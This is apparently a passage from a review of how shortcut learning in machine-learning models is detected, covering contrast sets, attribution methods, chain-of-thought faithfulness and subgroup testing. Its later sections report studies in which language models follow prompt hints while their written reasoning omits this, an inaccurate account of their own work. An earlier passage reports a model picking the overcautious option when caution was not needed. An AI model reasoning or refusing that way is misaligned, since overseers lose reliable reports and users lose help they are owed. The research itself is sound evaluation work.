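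*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes a RoBERTa model that judged statements against tables of facts. Training the model on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its answers to other altered examples but made it worse on the original tests.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model the peculiarities of the challenge set, a risk that *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses. McCoy and colleagues found an example when they added training data meant to remove a shortcut but left out some sentence types. The data included passive premises with hypotheses that did not follow from them, but none with hypotheses that did. BERT then got every pair of the missing type wrong, probably because it had learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive.

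### What a pass can mean

Passing a challenge set shows only that a model does not rely on the cue the set was built to test, and only for cases like those in the set. After BERT scored perfectly on HANS, McCoy and colleagues tested it on another collection of sentence pairs with shared words, which involved comparisons. On pairs whose correct answer was "non-entailment", its accuracy had risen from 28 to 73 per cent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones.

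A model can also pass because it generally prefers the answer that happens to be right. For example, a model that always recommended driving would pass the car wash test. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 scenarios in two versions, one with the hidden condition and one without it. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose correctly when the condition applied. When the condition did not apply, the model still chose the more cautious option in 18 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for people. All ten models in this experiment made that mistake more often than they overlooked a condition that applied.

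A correct answer may also depend on how strong the cue is. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, preferred driving in all six phrasings of the car-wash question. Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly the model preferred walking. If the need to bring the car had decided its answer, distance would have made no difference. But its preference for walking fell as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The model answered correctly at 50 or 100 metres because its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop ten metres away.

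## Contrast sets: small edits that change the right answer

A contrast set can expose a shortcut that nobody has identified, as well as the already suspected cues that a challenge set tests for. To build one, experts make small edits to an ordinary test case, and most of these edits change the right answer. A model that relies on something the edits did not change will repeat its old answer, which is wrong whenever the right answer has changed.

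Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed the method for language datasets.

### Gaps near the decision boundary

They use points on a plane to explain the problem. The points belong to two classes, and the line that correctly separates them, called the decision boundary, has a complicated shape. If the people collecting the data miss whole regions of the plane, a much simpler line may separate all the points they have. A model that has learned the simpler line still scores well on a test set from the same distribution, because that set has the same gaps.

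Nobody can fill every gap in a real dataset, so Gardner and colleagues pick one test point, which they call a pivot, and add new points close to it, including some on the other side of the true boundary. If the model's boundary is in the wrong place there, the model will misclassify some of the new points.

Formally, a contrast set for a case x is any sample of correctly labelled cases x′ for which d(x, x′) < ε, where d measures distance and ε is the radius of the circle around x. Because it is unclear how to measure the distance between two texts, the researchers let experts judge what counts as a small edit.

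### Editing a review and a picture question

One of the edited film reviews is by a viewer who had high hopes despite a bad review in the newspaper, "was extremely tolerant", sat through the whole film and felt "quite sick by the end". The editor made the review positive by changing "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy". The edited version still mentions the bad newspaper review, so a model that relied on the word "bad" would still answer "negative".

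In another dataset, NLVR2, the task is to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. One sentence correctly states that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face in one image. The editors made it false by changing "two" to "three", the dogs to cats, or "similarly" to "differently". They also kept the sentence and replaced a photograph with a similar one that made the sentence false.

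The editors were language-processing researchers, and in most cases they had made the original dataset. An edit usually took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took 17 to 50 hours. Film reviews took longer, at about seven minutes each, and three people spent about 70 hours editing and checking 588 of them. The editors did not look at any model's answers while they worked, because doing so could have tailored the set to that model's faults.

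### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested one model that was strong at the time on each. The last column gives the model's consistency, the share of sets in which it answers the original and every edited version correctly.

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary test | Edited cases | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Judge whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
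| PERSPECTRUM | Judge whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Count, sort or calculate from a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Check a sentence against two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| MATRES | Decide which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
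| UD English | Find the word that a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| ROPES | Apply a described cause to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO | Judge how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The datasets use different scoring rules, so the scores are comparable along a row but not down a column.

Models might do worse on the edited cases because those cases are harder. To check, the researchers took the tests for four datasets themselves, with nobody answering questions they had written. On film reviews, their accuracy fell by 0.4 points from the original cases to the edited ones, while the model's fell by 9.6. On Quoref, theirs fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so added difficulty may explain part of the model's drop.

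In DROP, some edits added a step of reasoning. The model scored 67.5 on a sample of these, but 47.3 on questions where the editor had changed the order of events. The original questions usually mention events in the same order as the passage, so a model could use that order to answer without working out the dates. The sample had only about 25 reordered questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

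### What consistency adds to accuracy

If a model uses only a cue that the edits don't change, it gives the same answer to both members of a pair. When the two have opposite labels, it gets exactly one right, so its accuracy is 50 per cent, as in Niven and Kao's balanced test of arguments. Its consistency, the share of pairs in which it gets both members right, is zero, however well the cue predicts the original labels.

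An experiment in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) shows the same effect with three labels. Crowd workers rewrote the premise of each SNLI pair twice, once for each of the two labels it did not already have, and left the hypothesis alone. A network that sees only the hypothesis must give the same answer to all three versions. If it is right about the original, it is wrong about both edits. If it is wrong about the original, it is right about exactly one of them. The network scored 69.0 per cent on the original pairs, so its score on the edited ones should be

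(100 − 69.0)/2 = 15.5 per cent.

Kaushik and colleagues report 15.4 per cent, less than half of what guessing would give.

Consistency also depends on the size of the sets. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every case right in 0.9² = 81 per cent of pairs and 0.9⁴ = 66 per cent of sets of four. NLVR2 has about three cases per set and IMDb has two, and this difference alone lowers consistency on NLVR2.

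The same calculation estimates how consistent a model would be if its errors on the original and edited versions were independent. For the film reviews, the estimate is 0.938 × 0.842 = 79.0 per cent, close to the 77.8 per cent in the table. For UD English, it is 0.647 × 0.460 = 29.8 per cent, but the consistency of the parser (a program that analyses sentence structure) was only 17.3 per cent, so it was less likely to be right about one version of a sentence when it was right about the other.

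An editor changed one of these sentences, "They demanded talks with local US commanders", to "They demanded talks with great urgency". The phrase starting with "with" modifies "talks" in the original and "demanded" in the edited version. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser chooses which word the phrase modifies based on the words "demanded talks with", and that the words that follow almost never change its choice. They doubt an ordinary test would have revealed this, because any particular three-word sequence is rare.

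### Training on edited cases

Researchers can also add edited cases to the training set, and they call the result counterfactually augmented data. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to revise about 2,500 film reviews so that the opposite label applied, the text still made sense and nothing changed unnecessarily. Each revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

When a training set contains both versions, every review appears once as positive and once as negative. A word that the workers had no reason to change, such as "horror" or "romantic", then occurs equally often with each label, so it no longer predicts the label.

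Kaushik and colleagues trained several models on original reviews, revised reviews or both, and tested them on each kind. The table gives accuracies for BERT and for a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that here used the words in a review but not their order.

| Training reviews | Word-based classifier, original | Word-based classifier, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
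| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The word-based classifier did badly on whichever kind of review it had not trained on. The revised reviews can't simply be harder, since a classifier trained on them scored 91.2 per cent on reviews of that kind. BERT's accuracy fell much less in both directions, perhaps because it had already learned from a great deal of other text. Replacing half of BERT's original training reviews with the same number of revised ones lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points on original reviews and raised it by 9 points on revised ones.

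The revised reviews also helped on other kinds of text. BERT trained on a mix of original and revised reviews scored 3.6 to 5.1 points higher on Amazon reviews, Twitter messages and Yelp reviews than BERT trained on the same number of reviews, all original.

### Mixed results from later studies

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) repeated the comparison with the sentence pairs. They trained RoBERTa on either 8,300 original and edited SNLI pairs or 8,300 ordinary ones, then tested it on the more varied MultiNLI collection. Training with the edited pairs gave no advantage over training on the same number of ordinary pairs, but it did give better results than training on the 1,700 original pairs alone.

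One test adds the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. RoBERTa did worse on it after training on the edited pairs than after training on the originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. They also found that the edited set contained only about 70 per cent as many different four-word sequences as ordinary data of the same size, because each edited sentence repeats most of the original.

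Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. If editors never change an intended feature, it appears with both labels, as a spurious cue would, and a model can learn to ignore it. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and an editor turns the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model can learn from this pair that the verb decides the answer and that "two" doesn't matter. It will then miss the contradiction if another editor changes "two" to "three".

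In a simple linear model where the intended features and the cue are equally strong, training on the edits provably gives a larger error than training without them if the edited features have less than about 77 per cent of the intended features' strength (measured by squared length).

Joshi and He then trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples, each set containing one type of edit. Training on inserted words gave higher accuracy on other insertions than training on ordinary examples (79.3 per cent against 74.9), but lower accuracy on replaced words (67.8 against 75.2) and changed negations (55.0 against 69.3). Including more types of edit in the same number of examples improved accuracy on MultiNLI.

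Edited data beat ordinary data only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. Joshi and He suggest that ordinary data keeps adding new features as it grows, while crowd workers keep making the same kinds of edit. The workers' habits also strengthened two known cues. In the edited data, negation was even more common in contradictions, and sentence pairs with many shared words were even more likely to be labeled "entailment".

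Huang and colleagues still recommend using edited cases as tests, and these results do not count against that use. A test is useful if it exposes one fault, but training data has to cover every feature that matters.

### Edits written by language models

Language models now write many of the edits. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) describes how Google's Gemini wrote two edited versions of each of 1,500 SNLI pairs, 3,000 in all. The researchers checked a tenth of the edited pairs by hand.

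Language models can also do the checking. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tests this on 529 edited reviews whose correct labels came from the votes of five people. Two language models, judging together, rejected 84 per cent of the edits that had failed to change the label as intended, and 94 per cent of the edits they accepted were correct. However, they also rejected half of the correct edits. A contrast set filtered this way has few wrong labels, but it may contain too few of the subtle edits that would test a model best.

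For logic puzzles, a program can work out the right answer. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) write each puzzle as formulas and change one operator, such as "less than" to "greater than". A solver computes the new answer before a language model rewords the sentence to match the change.

Some of the study's edits leave the correct answer unchanged. On one set of logic problems, the open model Gemma3-27B scored 81.2 per cent before any edits and 82.1 per cent after up to two such edits. Many individual answers had switched between right and wrong, but the switches nearly cancelled out in the average. A measure of consistency would count them. The study tested only small models, with at most 27 billion parameters, so leading models may be more consistent.

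*MATH-Perturb* (2025) edits maths problems so that they look almost the same but require a different method. A model that recognises the familiar problem and applies the usual steps will get the edited version wrong. Changing only the names and numbers would not reveal this, because the usual steps would still work.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses the opposite kind of edit, which removes a suspected cue from a sentence pair but keeps the right answer. A language model makes the edit, a program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier then becomes less confident in the label that the cue predicts, it was using the cue. Of ten cues that predicted labels in MultiNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. Both models had the same training pairs, so the correlations in the data could not have shown this difference.

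### Paired videos and current models

Contrast sets for video work in the same way. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer and colleagues) pairs similar videos that have the same question but opposite answers, and counts only pairs in which a model gets both right. Guessing scores 25 per cent, people score 92.9 per cent, and the best open model in the study scored 40.2 per cent. That model's ordinary accuracy, which counts each video separately, could have been as high as 70.1 per cent if it got one video right in every pair it failed.

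In *Same Clip, Different Moment*, Vasileva (2026) tested six current models on 207 dashcam recordings of real accidents. Editing software erased the other road user involved, such as a motorcyclist, and filled in the background. The models watched five seconds of video that ended half a second before the impact and decided whether to give a warning. Editing can leave visible traces, so Vasileva compared each erased version with one in which the software changed only the road user's colour.

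All six models gave fewer warnings when the road user was gone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave a warning for 172 of the recoloured clips, and 132 of those warnings disappeared. For GLM-5.3-Flash, 81 of 164 disappeared.

Some of the remaining warnings occurred because the software had not edited the clips properly. Two people inspected 100 of the erased clips and found that 19 still showed the road user or a replacement. The models' warning rates did not detectably change on those 19. On the other 81, erasing the road user lowered GPT-6 Astra's warning rate by 76.5 points, compared with 61.0 points for all 100. Including the failed edits therefore makes the model look less responsive to the hazard than it was.

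Vasileva also showed the erased clips to a person who did not know how the models had answered. This person warned on 6 of the 81 successful edits, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 25, and GLM-5.3-Flash on 31. Those two models were evidently reacting to something other than the road user, and they had also given many warnings before the danger appeared. The comparison depends on one observer, though that person had agreed with a panel of three on 19 of 20 unedited clips.

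### Disputed labels, new cues and untested cases

Four of the observer's six warnings were reasonable, because the software had erased the other vehicle but not the swerve of the camera car, which now seemed to veer off the road for no reason. "No warning" is not clearly the right answer for such a clip. Text edits can also leave the right answer unclear. In *LANTERN* (2026), one edited instruction asks for a reply "in all lowercase letters" and then forbids lowercase letters, while the answer key expects capitals. Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers check the label of every edited sentence pair, and discarded about 9 per cent of the data.

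Edits can also introduce new cues. BERT could tell revised film reviews from original ones 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If a cue such as genre perfectly predicted the original labels, a model trained on both kinds of review could follow that cue in reviews that looked original and predict the opposite label in reviews that looked revised. It would be right 77.3 per cent of the time without using the opinion in the review. Real cues are weaker, and BERT could hardly tell edited sentence pairs from originals. For *From Priors to Perception* (2026), three experts checked all 828 pairs of videos for unintended visual cues.

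Editors also choose which part of the boundary to test, so a model that passes may still be wrong about edits that nobody made, as Gardner and colleagues accept. In Bench-Capon's benefit problem, changing a man's age from 70 to 40 would not expose a network that grants the pensioners' benefit from the age of 50, because the network answers correctly at both ages. Results also depend on who makes the edits. BERT lost 4.9 points on the crowd workers' revisions of the film reviews, but 9.6 points on the experts' revisions of the same reviews.

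Every edited case also stays close to an original one. If all the chest scans in a test set come from two hospitals, the edited scans will look like scans from those hospitals, so a model could pass the test and still fail at a third hospital.

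## Explanations of the model: feature attributions and written reasoning

All the tests so far check only a model's answers, so they can miss a fault that appears only in untested cases. Another approach is to inspect how the model reaches its answers. An explanation could show developers that a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital's markings, without their having to collect scans from another hospital. Feature attributions try to explain an output by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. Language models can also write out their reasoning.

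### How LIME and SHAP score features

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one answer at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, for example by deleting random words from a text, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts these outputs as closely as possible, counting copies more if they are more like the original. For a text, the formula has one weight per word, which is used as that word's attribution score.

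Suppose a model accepts a benefit claim (output 1) only if the claimant is the patient's spouse and is in the UK. LIME is used to explain why the model accepted a claimant who meets both conditions. Changing either fact, or both, gives an output of 0. If the original and the three altered copies count equally, the average output is 0.5 when the claimant is a spouse and 0 when she isn't, so "spouse" gets a weight of 0.5, and so does "in the UK" by the same calculation.

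Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the model's average output and reveals the features one at a time. Each feature's score is how much revealing it changes the expected output, averaged over all possible orders. If half of all claimants are spouses and half are in the UK, independently of each other, the average output is 0.25.

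| Order | Change from "spouse" | Change from "in the UK" |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse first | 0.25 → 0.5 (+0.25) | 0.5 → 1 (+0.5) |
| In the UK first | 0.5 → 1 (+0.5) | 0.25 → 0.5 (+0.25) |
| Average | +0.375 | +0.375 |

The starting average and the scores add up to the model's output: 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one scoring method of this kind has this property and two others they consider desirable. Software estimates the scores because calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation. A case with 64 inputs, for example, has 2⁶⁴ possible sets of revealed features.

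Software that estimates SHAP values usually treats the features as independent, which changes the result when a cue and an intended feature are correlated. For example, suppose half the pictures in a dataset show cows on grass and half show camels on sand, and a classifier uses only the ground, with an output of 1 ("cow") for grass and 0 ("camel") for sand. By SHAP's exact definition, knowing that the animal is cow-shaped raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because all the cows are on grass. Shape and grass then score 0.25 each, although the classifier ignores shape. Treating them as independent gives grass 0.5 and shape 0, which correctly identifies the shortcut.

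### Newsgroup headers and a tag on horse pictures

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. For one message, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. Without the headers, the classifier instead used the names of people who posted often.

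A better-known success involves pictures of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared a neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6 and 80.5 per cent. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above those without.

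The researchers used a method that works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels to produce a heat map of the areas that contributed most. The neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider. For some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright notice. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. Researchers had used the collection for years without anyone reporting the notices.

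When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. It also classified a picture of a sports car in a meadow as a horse after they pasted the tag onto it.

The researchers also developed a way of sorting heat maps so that a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of individual maps. It shrinks the heat maps to the same size, groups similar ones, and identifies groups that are clearly separate from the rest. For the horse pictures, it found four groups. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it used the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

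The researchers already knew about the tag from individual heat maps, but the grouping also revealed a cue they had missed. The neural network needed square pictures, so they had padded non-square ones by repeating the pixels at the edge. Around aeroplanes, this usually made a plain blue border, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

### An important feature can still be misused

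The source tag should have had no influence, so a high score for it was enough to raise suspicion. A model is harder to judge when the right features get high scores. In the 2021 study *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij used SHAP and LIME on the networks they had trained on Bench-Capon's welfare benefit. They already knew from single-condition test sets which conditions the networks had failed to learn.

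In networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, most of the relevant features ranked above the 52 noise inputs by SHAP score, averaged over 500 ordinary test cases. But patient type was not among the top 20 features, and distance scored about the same as noise. These results correctly indicated a problem, since the networks did no better than chance on the condition that combines patient type and distance.

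In networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, patient type and distance both ranked high by SHAP score. These networks scored 64.44 per cent on the condition, though someone looking only at the SHAP scores would have concluded that they had learned it. The relevant features also ranked high in networks that were trained on 50,000 single-failure cases and had largely learned the condition. The researchers checked ten LIME explanations for each combination of network and training set, 120 in all, and found nothing that contradicted SHAP.

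The distance condition shows why such scores can mislead. It is an "exclusive or", met when either the patient is an in-patient or the claimant lives far away, but not both. If each fact is true for half of the claimants, independently of the other, knowing only one fact leaves the chance of eligibility at 0.5, while knowing both determines eligibility. For a network that applies the condition perfectly, the first fact that SHAP reveals therefore doesn't change the expected output, and the second raises or lowers it by 0.5. Averaged over both orders, each fact scores +0.25 when the network accepts a claimant and −0.25 when it refuses one.

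Suppose another network has the condition backwards, so it accepts people who live far from an in-patient or close to an out-patient and gets every case wrong. The signs of its scores are reversed, but each fact still has a score of size 0.25 in every case. Ranking the facts by average score size therefore cannot distinguish this network from the perfect one.

LIME has a different problem with this condition, because the importance it assigns to the two facts depends on how quickly it discounts less similar copies. Both facts get a weight of zero if all four combinations of them count equally, but one third if each change to the original case halves how much a copy counts.

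A tester could plot the distance scores separately for in-patients and out-patients, but would first have to suspect that the two features interact. Bench-Capon had the same difficulty in 1993.

A low score doesn't prove a fault either. Sex had little influence even in networks that had largely learned the age condition, because sex matters only for claimants between 60 and 65.

### Cues that nobody suspects

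Lapuschkin and colleagues did not know about the tag when they made their heat maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reliably reveal cues that researchers do not already know about. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a cue to every image of one class: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

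To confirm that a classifier relied on the cue, the researchers added it to images that the classifier had placed in other classes. This changed the answer to the cue's class more than 85 per cent of the time in the classifiers they called "spurious", and less than 10 per cent of the time in the "normal" ones. They then compared heat maps from four gradient-based methods, which measure how small changes to each pixel affect the output. They did not test LIME or SHAP.

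The heat maps usually highlighted a visible cue if the image contained one. For spurious classifiers that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, the heat maps of tagged images had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to a map highlighting only the tag, where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. The normal classifiers did not use the tag, but their heat maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence that a classifier relies on it.

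A tester who does not suspect a cue may look only at images without it. On such images, the heat maps of the spurious and normal classifiers had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. The maps differed, but a tester with only one classifier has no second set to compare.

None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background. Ribeiro and colleagues had described a similar weakness in LIME, which hides patches of a picture to explain a model's prediction. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, hiding patches will not reveal this.

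Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people who had not been warned about possible spurious cues, the median rating for a classifier that relied on such a cue was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifier. Among those who had been warned, only users of TCAV gave a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names beforehand, so it suits people who already suspect a particular cue.

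*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this result is. It proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation when the cue is unknown, and concludes that some may be effective.

Two ways of inspecting the same model can also disagree. Language models such as BERT use attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each word when it processes the others. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, trained models to put more attention on words that people had marked as reasons for the correct label. The attention weights changed, but the SHAP scores did not change to match. In a separate experiment, the researchers added exclamation marks to positive film reviews and question marks to negative ones. Tests on a challenge set with the punctuation reversed showed that training with the marked words made models less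 sensitive to this cue when it was strong.

### From an explanation to a test

The heat maps suggested that the tag mattered, and cutting and pasting it confirmed this. An explanation used this way provides a hypothesis that researchers can test by changing the input. A correlation in the training data can also provide one.

UNMASK, the August 2026 program by Ravuru and Srivastava, finds suspected cues as well as editing them out of texts. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. UNMASK runs these programs on labelled examples and keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then edits those patterns out of texts to see whether the classifier uses them.

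Some strongly predictive patterns fail this last check. Having "always" or "every" in the first sentence of a pair and "never" or "no" in the second multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern. In two collections of film reviews, UNMASK tested 13 patterns that predicted sentiment and found that BERT did not depend on any of them. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because the patterns were words that express the opinion itself. An edit that keeps the opinion has to express it in some other way, which BERT could still recognise.

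They also used the confirmed cues to adjust BERT's training on sentence pairs. The best adjustment raised its accuracy on HANS, the challenge set that tests reliance on shared words, by 12.58 points to about 65 per cent.

UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can recognise, so it misses cues such as topic or writing style. Its edits also do not always keep the correct label; in a sample of 100 that the program had accepted, 94 did. When several cues occur together, it normally removes them all at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each.

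### Whether written reasoning mentions a cue

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that these steps have an advantage over other ways of inspecting a model because they are already in ordinary language, so nobody has to work out what a heat map or an internal number means. But the model may not have used those steps to produce its answer. For example, multimodal models can describe images they never received.

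In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added text to prompts that suggested a particular answer. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, this changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention it. Later studies use the same basic design. *CRoS* (2026) describes one version in detail:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint, and keep the question if the answer is right.
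2. Ask it again with a hint that suggests a particular wrong answer.
3. Count the cases in which the model switches to that wrong answer.
4. Work out the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

*CRoS* uses open-ended questions because a model could match the hint by accident in a multiple-choice test. With four options, a model that switched to a wrong answer at random would choose the hinted one a third of the time.

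In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* tested 12 open models with six kinds of hint and found an overall rate of 69.7 or 82.6 per cent, depending on which automatic classifier judged the reasoning. The studies are hard to compare because they used different hints, models and ways of judging the reasoning, so the higher rates do not show that models became more likely to acknowledge hints between 2025 and 2026.

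The result also depends on which text the judge reads. Reasoning models often produce a long "thinking" text followed by a shorter answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open models had followed a misleading hint. In 11.8 per cent of them, neither text acknowledged the hint. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search, which is a crude measure, found acknowledgements in 93 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's thinking texts and in none of its answers.

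A rate of acknowledgement does not show how often a model follows a hint without acknowledging it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) therefore also measures how often the answer follows the cue. From its definitions,

silent following = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that record the decision to follow it).

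Suppose two models each record the decision to follow the cue in half of the cases where they follow it, but one follows it in 4 per cent of all cases and the other in 40 per cent. The first model then follows the cue without recording it in 2 per cent of all cases, and the second in 20 per cent.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a reasonable objection to calling every omission a false explanation, since even an honest account of a decision leaves things out. Omissions still make shortcuts harder to find, however. A tester can remove a cue that the reasoning mentions and see whether the answer changes, but the model may still have used a cue when the reasoning mentions none.

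### When the answer stops depending on the written steps

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how written steps can become disconnected from answers. They trained small language models from scratch on two million arithmetic problems, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The arithmetic wraps around after 96, so −1 becomes 96. The middle expression is the written reasoning. To test whether a model used it, the researchers replaced the first number in that expression with a random one. If 18 becomes 50, a model that uses the written step should answer 50 − 19 = 31. A model that still answers 96 is working directly from the original problem.

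In some training sets, the researchers also put errors in a share of the middle steps but left the final answers unchanged. The models learned to use the written steps when the share of wrong ones was below a threshold, but above it they increasingly ignored the steps and worked out the answer directly from the problem. The threshold depended on how many errors the researchers had put in the problems.

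When the training data had no errors, working from the written step and working directly from the problem both gave perfect answers. The models learned to use the written step, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a preference for simple rules, since this takes one operation instead of two. Once many steps were wrong, working directly from the problem predicted the final answer better. These are tiny models with a single reasoning step, so the error threshold is weak evidence about large ones. But the results show that a model can learn to write reasoning it does not use simply by learning to predict its training data.

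### Training models to ignore hints

Developers can also train a model to resist hints. In consistency training, the model learns to respond to a question the same way with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin compared four versions of this training on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026). The models answered with a single letter, so the study measured the effect of hints on answers, not on written reasoning.

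All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often, but they also made them follow correct ones less often. In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, the drop for correct hints was 1.10 to 1.36 times the drop for wrong ones. In the eighth, the model followed wrong hints almost as often after training as before. The drops for correct and wrong hints were measured on different questions, because a hint can correct a model only if its first answer was wrong. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested both kinds of hint on the same questions, all of which the models had got wrong without a hint. Training again reduced the influence of both kinds by about the same amount.

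The training objective explains much of this. A model can fully satisfy it by ignoring every hint, and four fifths of the hints in training were wrong, so training did little to teach the models when to rely on a hint. Earlier evaluations of the four methods used only wrong hints, so they could not have detected the loss.

The effect also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, the hint always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong hints.

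Gupta and colleagues then examined a few attention heads, components that pass information between words. Earlier work had found that these heads carry hints to the answer. The researchers replaced the heads' activity with their activity on the same question without the hint. This corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the errors that hints still caused after training, while doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 per cent. The trained models still used the same heads to follow hints, but they followed hints less often.

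## Accuracy by subgroup and at other sites

An accuracy figure is an average, so a tester can often learn more by scoring subgroups of the test cases separately. The tester can also learn more by testing the model on data from a different place, such as a hospital that supplied no training images. Neither method requires access to the model's internals.

### Worst-group accuracy

Suppose a cue matches the correct one of two labels in 95 per cent of cases. A model that uses only the cue scores 95 per cent overall. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is zero, because it is wrong in every case where the cue points to the wrong label.

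To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95 per cent of the waterbirds are in front of water and 95 per cent of the landbirds in front of a forest. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and one of these, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

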